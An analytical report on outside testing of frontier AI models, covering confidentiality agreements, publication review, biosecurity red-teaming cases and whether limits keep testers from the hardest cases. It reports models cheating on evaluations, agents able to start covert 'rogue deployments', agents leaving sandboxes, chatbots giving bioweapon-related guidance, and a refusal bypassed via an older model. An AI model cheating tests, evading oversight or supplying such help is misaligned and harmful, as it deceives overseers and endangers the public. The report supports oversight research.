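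Companies differ in how much they reveal about who tests for them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), in which OpenAI names the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company confirmed that it used outside organizations but preferred not to name them. Such secrecy can make later problems harder to investigate. When the faulty test environments of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, became known, a public list of its clients would have shown journalists and regulators whom to ask.

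Evaluators also protect developers' identities. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". They call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in a conversation know which company it is. Staff practice answering awkward questions before they start work. They learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a particular model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access. The policy also warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens and about betting on public prediction markets.

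Much of this protects commercial information, since the date of an evaluation can reveal a release date. It also restricts what METR's staff can say about safety. They may comment on developers only from public information, even when they know more about unreleased models. Except in official communications, they should also avoid blanket statements, such as saying that no lab has a model close to being able to do a certain task.

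The largest gap in OpenAI's excerpts is that they give testers no permission to voluntarily warn a government or another developer. Testers may disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. US trade-secret law protects contractors who report a suspected violation of law to the government in confidence, but this may not cover a warning about a model that gives dangerous answers, because releasing such a model is often legal.

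The developer can warn other companies itself. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and in February 2026 published a progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities. If a tester's jailbreak also works on another member's model, the developer could tell that company through the Forum. But developers outside the Forum may not be warned, and the tester may never learn whether the developer shared the warning.

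### How publication review works in practice

METR has been unusually candid about the agreements it works under. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, all done under NDA, that didn't amount to audits or meaningful oversight.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve. The two sides had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

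METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if cheating counted as success, but it considered neither figure robust. OpenAI approved the text despite these unflattering findings, which is good evidence that its reviewers kept to the understanding on this occasion. It is weaker evidence about the review system as a whole, because the public sees only the reports that pass.

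METR had attached the same notice to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For the earlier GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions. A list like this is more useful than a general assurance because readers can judge whether such items could have affected the conclusions.

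The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the developers' side. It treats confidentiality agreements as part of "security readiness", alongside data handling and access controls, and expects assessors to show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they get it. It also says developers should give assessors only the information they need. The paper describes emerging practices, not binding standards. It leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work and sets out no right for assessors to publish.

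The Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming the developer's own tests, checking safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. How much secrecy a developer can justify depends partly on the purpose. If a developer hires a biologist to help its staff design a test, it can reasonably keep the results internal. But if it tells the public that outside experts have confirmed a model's safety, readers need to know how those experts reached their conclusion and whether the developer could have stopped them from publishing a different one.

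### Publishing without the developer's approval

In early 2026, METR tried an arrangement that gave developers less control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report, but had no right to approve the report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

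METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust. None of the four companies could veto this finding, though it is uncomfortable for all of them.

The participating companies still had other ways to influence the result. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymize their own non-public information. METR promised to flag these redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment.

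METR also sometimes chose to leave out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it needs good relations with the companies to get access to their models, and it would still need them if the approval clause were removed.

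### What David Relman could and couldn't say

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and biosecurity expert who has advised the US government, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reported his account of one evening's exchange. The chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to known treatments, then described how to release it and pointed out a security weakness in a large public transit system. Relman said the chatbot was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk.

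The article doesn't say exactly what Relman reported to the company, or when. According to Relman, the company added some guardrails after his testing, but he considered them insufficient. Readers have only his side because an anonymous company can't publicly defend itself. Outsiders also can't check whether the guardrails were as weak as he thought.

Relman declined to name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker, but he asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. If the agreement had let him speak freely, he would presumably still have hidden the pathogen but named the chatbot, and the public would have learned which company to question.

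It is unclear why he could describe the exchange. Under terms like OpenAI's, an unreleased model's answers are confidential too, so his contract may have been narrower, or the company may have let him discuss the exchange.

Hiding the company's name may also have had a safety benefit. If the guardrails were insufficient, naming the product would have shown attackers which product to target. But once the company has repaired or withdrawn the model, keeping the name secret mainly protects the company's business and reputation.

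### Kevin Esvelt's transcripts and the companies' replies

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave The New York Times transcripts of conversations with publicly available chatbots. In one, ChatGPT discussed spreading biological material from a weather balloon. In others, Google's Gemini ranked diseases by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude supplied a recipe for a toxin to sterilize rodents, which Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt to people. He withheld other conversations because he considered them too dangerous to share. The Times article describes this as his own decision and mentions no contract.

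The companies replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model was publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI said the balloon example didn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. She added that Anthropic's refusal thresholds for biology are so strict that Claude refuses some harmless questions.

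The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed ways to spread infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often struggle more with turning a virus into a weapon than with making it. Other researchers cited in the article doubt that chatbots help much with the full range of laboratory work.

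None of this settles how dangerous the answers were. But because Esvelt shared the text, people with no stake in the companies could read it and disagree with the companies' replies. Relman's exchange had no such check. If a company replies that an answer is harmless and easy to find elsewhere, it can't consistently cite public danger as a reason to keep a tester from publishing it.

Fear of professional reprisal, as well as NDAs, can keep scientists quiet. Another scientist, who asked for anonymity because of this fear, told the newspaper that Google's Deep Research tool had produced 8,000 words of partly inaccurate instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. Better contract terms would do little to prevent such reprisal.

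### Arguments for and against strict agreements

The best argument for a strict NDA is that nobody can take back a leaked jailbreak or protocol. Testers can also misjudge what is safe to publish. A developer that has seen many similar attacks may notice a risk that one tester would miss.

Attackers also target evaluators. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An agreement that limits what testers store would reduce what attackers could steal.

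Confidentiality can also give testers more access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI might have shared less if METR had been free to publish everything, and METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence.

A company can protect its information without controlling the evaluator's conclusions. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous outside evaluations. This shows that developers will sometimes share such information without a veto over the public report. But this was only one pilot, and the companies already knew METR and could withdraw quietly. They might not offer an unfamiliar evaluator the same terms.

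The main argument against strict NDAs is that they let developers leave faults unfixed. If the tester can't speak publicly, the developer can settle for a partial repair, and customers have no reason to complain. Public scrutiny can show where a repair falls short. Esvelt said Anthropic had changed Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to agriculture. When The New York Times asked about it, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which then went into detail. Anthropic said it had set up the switch on purpose because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Readers can at least judge that explanation, but they know nothing about the repairs to Relman's chatbot.

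Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the testing, even when the developer publishes a score. OpenAI's playbook includes two examples. METR's first result for GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could handle tasks of about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. In a cyber test, models performed up to 59% better when given a token budget ten times as large. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell whether the testers checked for cheating or gave the model enough tokens.

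OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state what the test was meant to show, which system and safeguards it covered, how much effort the testers spent and how they checked the result. But the list is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook doesn't define which concerns are serious enough to justify leaving something out. A developer could therefore use the exception to hide a method that is embarrassing but not dangerous.

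The danger of publishing probably doesn't fully explain how little some developers disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out. If one company could safely publish a detail about its method, the others could probably have published the same detail about theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores a wider group of companies, also found limited openness about evaluation methods and limited third-party involvement.

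### Arrangements between secrecy and full publication

**Timed disclosure** gives the developer a fixed period to respond before the tester may publish. Because a jailbreak may still work when that period ends, an NDA could let the tester publish different information at different times. After 90 days, for example, the tester could reveal that a named model's biology safeguards have a serious weakness and say whether the developer has fixed it. The tester would keep the prompt itself secret until it no longer worked on any widely used model. The developer could ask for more time but would have to give a safety reason.

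If an attacker could plausibly rediscover the weakness even from this limited statement, the tester should name a broader hazard area or wait. The deadline would still pressure the developer, since its silence would eventually become public.

**Reports to government** help when publishing the details would be unsafe. The NDA can name an agency, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK's AI Security Institute, and let the tester send it the full finding over a secure channel without the developer's permission. The developer should get a copy so it can correct mistakes. If a fault affects other companies, the clause could give the developer a few days to warn them and let the tester warn them if the developer doesn't. An agency may have no power to make the developer act, but it could compare reports from different testers and notice that several models share a weakness.

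**Public summaries with restricted annexes** give everyone the conclusions but show the evidence to only one group of readers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies a version of this to a developer's own safety report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR's published review discusses the passages that Anthropic planned to remove. The public can't read those passages but can read METR's opinion of them. METR reviewed two versions of the report, from February and March, and published an appendix on how its two reviews differed.

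A short statement about redactions can partly serve the same purpose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident over six days at the company's premises. They state at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers must trust the investigators' judgment of what is important. For example, companies removed several interesting details that supported the main claims of the *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR didn't consider them important enough to qualify its statement.

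A developer could make such statements more informative by labeling each redaction as a public danger, a trade secret or something else. An outside expert with access to the full text could then check the labels. Some developers would label embarrassing passages as trade secrets, but they would have to defend the label to an expert who had read them.

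## Whether the limits keep testers from the hardest cases

A hardest case is a plausible route to grave harm that testers could check fully only by doing at least one of the following:

- getting complete dangerous detail out of the model
- pursuing one line of questions for a long time
- combining hazard areas
- letting the model act on realistic systems.

The hardest cases here are those that are hardest to test for, even if the attack itself is simple. If a model coached a trained biologist through months of failed experiments, the biologist would only have to keep asking questions, but a tester with only an afternoon would never see it happen.

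The worry that limits keep testers away from such cases rests on four premises:

1. Some hardest cases lie outside what testers may do.
2. Testers obey the limits or stop short of them.
3. Substitute tasks don't fully replace the barred tests.
4. No other group covers the gap.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true of the same case. A contract may forbid a private tester to ask about nuclear weapon design, for example, but this leaves no gap in testing if government physicists ask the same questions. So the argument can hold for one hazard but not another.

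### What testers may not do

Some of the hardest cases are clearly out of bounds. Private testers can't check a model's answers against classified weapons data. Since the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic has also asked outside evaluators to run cyber tests in a closed sandbox by default, so testers who follow that practice usually won't see what the model would do on a network that strangers use.

It is harder to tell how often rules prevent testers from asking for more detail. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people frequently included prohibitions, whereas instructions for models used as attackers often stated that no ethical constraints applied. Human experts, who are best placed to recognize a dangerous answer, may therefore work under the tighter rules. But many of those rules may be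 unrelated to weapons, and some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

One of the more detailed public accounts of contracted scope comes from Amazon (2025), in its technical report on the Nova models. Amazon hired a different partner for each kind of weapon:

- Deloitte asked a panel of 30 questions about biology, then probed further wherever the model had given a potentially concerning answer.
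- A chemistry group at Carnegie Mellon University ran automated tests on 39 hazardous chemicals. It also explored "aggregation" attacks by hand, using scenarios about buying chemicals and mixing them remotely.
- Nemesys Insights had eight experts, in two teams, develop plans for two nuclear and radiological scenarios over a six-hour planning cycle.

These contracts allowed follow-up questions and grave scenarios, so developers do not always forbid them. However, six hours is far less time than a real group might spend on a plan. Amazon also describes no exercise that combined the partners' areas. A plot that needed both chemical and biological help could therefore have gone untested, even if neither contract prohibited anything important.

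A tester who sees a gap in the agreed scope can also ask the developer to widen it. OpenAI gave SecureBio a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, and the best-placed biology testers may face no limit on depth of detail. The first premise is therefore well supported for classified data, live networks, and material that is illegal to produce. It remains unproven for biology because most of the contracts that would settle it are confidential.

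### How testers behave near the limits

The framing study left out several companies' closed models because the companies did not reply to requests for permission to attack them. This is only one team, but it followed a limit that nobody had stated, and its results cover fewer models as a consequence.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews, many of them from 2023, and observed three public events. They found that contracted testers often decided not to discuss a safety issue with the company that had hired them, because they wanted to be free to speak or write about it later without violating their NDAs. In these cases, secrecy kept the developer from hearing about a problem that a tester had already found. Singh and colleagues don't count how many testers did this or say how serious the issues were.

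Lists of harms narrow what testers look for. One practitioner said that people with a list of known problems "often lean back on that list", even when the organizers encourage them to look beyond it. Open-ended instructions avoid this but can leave known dangers untested. Contracted testers also rarely learned what a company had done about their findings, so they had little way of knowing which difficult leads had been worth the time.

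*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One worked at a large social media company, on a team of four who each monitored assigned keywords. He said their discussions stayed within those keywords and had no broader goal. Another worked for an outside firm and had been producing fake news of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the material might be useful for promotion, then furiously ordered the team to halt its attacks. He thought they wanted the defenders to win.

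The halted attacks are the clearest example in these interviews of a limit that stopped testers partway through their work, but that limit concerned misinformation rather than weapons. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and most dealt with harms to ordinary consumers. A pathogen expert might push back harder against a manager, or might have more to lose by doing so.

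Some testers examine models more deeply because a company hired them. An academic who had worked for several developers told Singh and colleagues that she used her expertise for "the depth work that might not otherwise happen", and that she learned something from each model that she could use on the next. She didn't depend on the income, though, and a tester who needs the next contract may be more reluctant to press for wider scope.

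The framing study provides the only experimental evidence on this question. The researchers took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to name a harm broadly, more narrowly or very specifically. They gave each version to the same attacking model and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Broad area of harm | Narrower area | One specific harm |
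|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Narrower instructions produced fewer successes for autonomy and physical harm, but not consistently for psychological harm. The drop for physical harm was much steeper against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, where success fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% with specific ones. The researchers attribute this to refusals. Instructions that defined harm explicitly also succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%), although other differences between the original exercises might explain this.

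These results show that a change of wording can alter what a test finds, but not that narrow wording keeps testers from finding the most serious flaws. An attacker with broad instructions may succeed more often because it can choose easier harms, and the success rate counts a mild harm the same as a catastrophic one. The attackers were language models, and the researchers call for studies with human participants.

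### How a bounty steers effort

A bounty can discourage a line of work without forbidding it. In OpenAI's biology program, the $50,000 top prize requires one universal jailbreak that clears the whole predefined challenge. Suppose a participant has 100 spare hours and estimates a 10% chance of winning. Spending those hours on the challenge would be worth $5,000 on average. If the same person spent them testing whether the model could coach someone through a long project, the result might be more alarming, but any payment would be at OpenAI's discretion.

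The winning condition also rules out long follow-up, one feature of a hardest case, because it requires a single prompt that works from a clean chat. A year without a winner would therefore be little evidence of what a patient user could get over a long conversation.

Some evidence suggests that testers respond to pay in this way, though it comes from crowdwork, not bounties. Singh and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that crowdworkers took shortcuts to finish more tasks and earn more. Some wrote one template for an insult and swapped in different words, without considering whether the attack was useful. Bounty participants are more expert and can't win by volume, so they probably waste less effort, but they still have to choose whether to work on the problem that pays or the one that worries them.

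A developer could reduce this effect by offering a separate prize for a credible lead outside the set questions. The participant would describe the lead without pursuing it, and the developer's staff would check it, so the participant would not have to produce more dangerous text to prove the lead was worth paying for.

### Time, access and skill

Many of the hardest cases would go untested even if developers abolished every rule about content. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a team can't study a plot that would take months to carry out, whatever its contract permits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely get access more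 than a few weeks before launch, and that the developer decides whether they get it at all.

Testers are limited by their access as well as by time. Most outside evaluators have "black-box" access: they can question the model and read its answers but can't see inside it. With "grey-box" access they can see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With "white-box" access they can examine everything and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone can't show with high confidence what a model can do. Evaluators who get no access before release have to use the public product, where request limits may leave them with too few results to be statistically significant.

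Testers' skills also limit what they can test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites earlier research in which most employees who did red teaming had limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Most testing was also in English only. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

| What holds the tester back | Example | What would help |
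|---|---|---|
| Rules | a bounty covers biology but not cyberattacks | wider scope, or a second agreement |
| Time | under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | earlier access, or testing that continues after release |
| Access | the evaluator sees answers but not the model's internals | grey-box or white-box access |
| Skill | nobody on the team can tell whether an answer would work | specialists, training, joint teams |

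These constraints interact. If a team runs out of time before it reaches a forbidden question, removing the rule against that question doesn't change what the team tests. The rule may start to limit testing if the developer triples the time available.

The limitations evaluators have stated in public are mostly about time, access and control over what they can publish. METR's reservations about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol were that OpenAI had the right to block some conclusions and that results depended on how METR counted cheating. SecureBio's virology scores left out questions that the model refused. AISI found its GPT-5.5 jailbreak using malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied, so it is unknown what other requests would have shown. None of these is a complaint that a rule kept the evaluator from asking a dangerous question.

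That is some evidence, though weak, that rules about content are not the main obstacle, because an evaluator may not be free to complain. Under OpenAI's published excerpts, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so a tester might need permission even to reveal which subjects were off limits.

### What substitutes leave untested

The third premise is easy to accept as worded, because hardly any substitute *fully* replaces a real test. The more important question is how much the substitutes miss, which depends on why the case is hard.

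Substitutes work best when the obstacle is dangerous material. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured whether novices could do the work, but gave none of them a pathogen. Planning exercises like the one at Nemesys can show whether a model helps experts improve a plot that nobody will carry out. Both methods let testers learn something about the step that worries them while avoiding most of the danger.

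Deeper access to a model could make some dangerous elicitation unnecessary. An evaluator with grey-box access could give the model several possible answers to a sensitive question and measure which one it assigns the highest probability, without having it write a protocol. Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence that red teamers who can examine a model's internal state get more robust results than those who can only question it. But a model may assign the highest probability to a correct answer that it would never have produced by itself, and someone still has to write the correct answer for the test.

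Substitute tests are weaker when the danger comes from combining the parts. A model might do well on separate tests of chemistry, planning and persuasion but lose track of a project that needs all three. It might also do better than its separate scores suggest, by applying a solution from one area to a problem in another. Testers can try a harmless project that is just as long and varied, such as organizing a complicated but legal experiment. That would measure persistence and coordination, but not whether safeguards detect a dangerous plan spread over many innocent requests.

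Tests on realistic systems best show what a substitute can miss. When Irregular's sandbox turned out to be open and AISI's agents used the internet in unintended ways, the developers learned things about their models that closed tests had not made clear. Anthropic later reproduced similar behavior in simulated sandboxes with its Siren test, so a substitute could detect the problem once people knew what to look for. But good behavior in a simulation is less reassuring when the model suspects it is in one, as the newest models often did.

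### Who else could run the barred tests

Government staff fill part of the gap. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, questioned Claude about nuclear weapons, so someone does seem to test the hardest cases for this hazard, at least at Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI had deeper access than most outsiders get when they tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

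But these tests depend on the developer's cooperation, and without it the gap remains. The public also can't tell how much of a hazard the officials covered, because a statement that government experts tested a model could mean months on the worst scenarios or a few days on a list of questions. Security clearance doesn't give officials more time or make them experts in every field.

Developers' own teams have more time with the model than anyone else, can use unrestricted versions, and don't have to negotiate scope. Most outside testers don't have nearly the resources to run automated jailbreak searches on the scale of OpenAI's. Amazon's internal team developed over 300 attack techniques and tried them singly and in combination. If one of the hardest cases needs a long investigation but no illegal material, employees are probably best able to investigate it.

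*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the documents mostly cover categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

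A company with a low score may still look for risks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and OpenAI's open-ended testing has uncovered risks that nobody had listed. But outsiders have little reason to assume that employees cover whatever contracted testers can't, because employees are subject to the same criminal law and their managers can stop a test without explaining why to anyone outside.

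The fourth premise is therefore weakest for nuclear weapons, where cleared staff do some of the work. It is more plausible for plots that combine hazard areas, because a specialist agency, contractor and internal team can each reasonably think the combination is someone else's job.

### What a report of "no finding" means

Barring some cases from testing makes testers more likely to miss a serious flaw. Suppose a model has one such flaw, and there is a 70% chance that it lies where testers are permitted to look. If testers who look in the right place find it 80% of the time, their chance of finding it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and their chance of missing it is 44%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

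Now suppose that the barred cases are more dangerous than average, and there is a 60% chance that the flaw is among them. The testers are as competent as before, with an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it is in the cases they may test. But their overall chance of finding it falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, so they miss it 68% of the time.

| | Barred cases hold 30% of the likelihood | Barred cases hold 60% |
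|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the flaw | 44% | 68% |
| The same, if testers find 90% of flaws where they may look | 37% | 64% |
| The same, with three independent teams under the same rules | 31% | 60% |
| The same, if the developer opens a third of the barred cases to one team | 36% | 52% |

If there is a 60% chance that the flaw lies in the barred cases, adding two teams reduces the chance of missing it by only 8 percentage points, because all three teams avoid the same cases. Opening a third of the barred cases reduces it by 16 points, assuming that testers do equally well there. If the chance that the flaw lies in the barred cases is only 30%, adding two teams helps more than opening a third of those cases.

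Substitutes can recover much of the loss. If they caught 40% of the flaws in the barred cases, the 68% chance of a miss would fall to 44%, the same as in the original example. This is a good reason to spend money on better substitutes, even though none is perfect.

A report of "no finding" is weak evidence that a model has no serious flaw. Suppose people thought before the test that there was a 50% chance of such a flaw. If the test had a 44% chance of missing it, a report of "no finding" lowers that probability to about 31%. If the chance of a miss was 68%, the probability falls only to about 40%. Any remaining flaw is also likely to be where nobody looked. In the second example, there is about an 88% chance that it is in the barred cases.

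Real models can have many flaws of different severity, and no one knows in advance how likely each place is to contain one. Two honest experts could estimate 30% and 60% for the same place and have no quick way to settle the disagreement. The calculation is more useful as a reason to publish what a test left out than as an estimate of safety.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* makes the related point that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms it never told testers to look for. Developers still cite red teaming among their evidence that a model is safe, although some practitioners would say it was never meant to show that. One told Singh and colleagues that "nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe", because a separate stage of measurement does that. A careful report would list the testers' hazard areas, depth, time and access, and give the result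 as "no finding within these limits".

### The case for keeping the limits

Eliciting more detail from a model is worth the risk only if the result could change a decision. Suppose testers already have good evidence that a model can supply most of a dangerous method, and the developer has responded with its strongest safeguards. Eliciting the last step would make the report more alarming and create a working protocol, but it would not change what the developer does.

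Fuller testing is more valuable when a decision depends on the missing step. A developer may want to release a model with light safeguards because it believes the model can't complete a dangerous task. If that belief is wrong, a test that stops early won't reveal the mistake. Fuller tests can also correct false alarms, as when an answer looks dangerous but a specialist who sees the rest finds that the method would fail. Charnock and colleagues suggest the deepest access for models whose abilities have jumped, or whose release depends on the evaluation. The same rule would suit decisions about how far testers push a model for a complete answer.

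Evaluators who can retrain a model or examine its classifiers learn how to defeat its safeguards, and that knowledge could leak. A dishonest evaluator could also use an unrestricted model to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that ordinary precautions would probably deal with most of the danger. They list accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, records of every file opened, and secure rooms at the developer's offices.

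These precautions work well for trade secrets, which lose much of their value in a few years, but they are less reassuring for a method of mass killing. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader of a protocol has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it each year. The chance of a leak is then about 4% a year with 20 readers and about 1% with five. Even 1% may be too high if the protocol would work and has added nothing to the decision.

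Tests on realistic systems can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, as the attacks in 2026 did. No developer could have obtained consent from everyone its model might attack.

The risks justify some limits better than others. A ban on writing out a complete protocol prevents a serious danger. But contracts often cover only one hazard area because the company hired one kind of specialist, and companies usually set five-day deadlines because they want to release their products. Longer tests and joint teams of different specialists would let testers reach some of the hardest cases without eliciting more dangerous text.

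### How to measure the effect

A study with matched teams could show how much the rules matter. The developer would plant about 20 harmless flaws in a test version of a model. Each flaw might expose an invented "secret" that the safeguards are supposed to protect. Testers could extract some secrets in a short exchange, while others would require a long conversation, a combination of two subjects or a request for complete detail. Since the secrets are fictional, even a team with no restrictions would produce nothing dangerous.

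The researchers would match teams by skill and randomly assign half of each matched group to ordinary rules and half to wider ones. They would also give half the teams one week and the other half three. This would separate the effect of the rules from that of time. Every team would have the same model, tools and pay, and graders wouldn't know which rules a team had followed.

About 20 teams would be enough to detect a large effect. If teams typically differ by 15 percentage points in the share of flaws they find, ten teams under each set of rules would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 36 teams under each set, and recruiting that many qualified teams would be expensive. A study with 20 teams would also be too small to show reliably whether wider rules help more when testers have more time.

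The study would also have a weakness, because the researchers decide where to plant the flaws. If testers can find most of them only by asking forbidden questions, the wider rules will look essential. The results would show how well teams find planted flaws under each set of rules, but not how many real flaws lie in the forbidden cases.

To estimate what share of forbidden questions would reveal a serious problem, developers could ask contracted testers to log, in general terms, each question they wanted to ask but didn't, and whether a rule, the deadline or something else stopped them. Staff with the right clearance or expertise could then run a random sample of the forbidden questions in a secure environment and publish only how many revealed a serious problem. If none of 200 randomly chosen questions did, the share among all the logged forbidden questions would probably be below about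 1.5%, and the developer could use that result to defend its limits. The log would still omit any question that never occurred to the testers.
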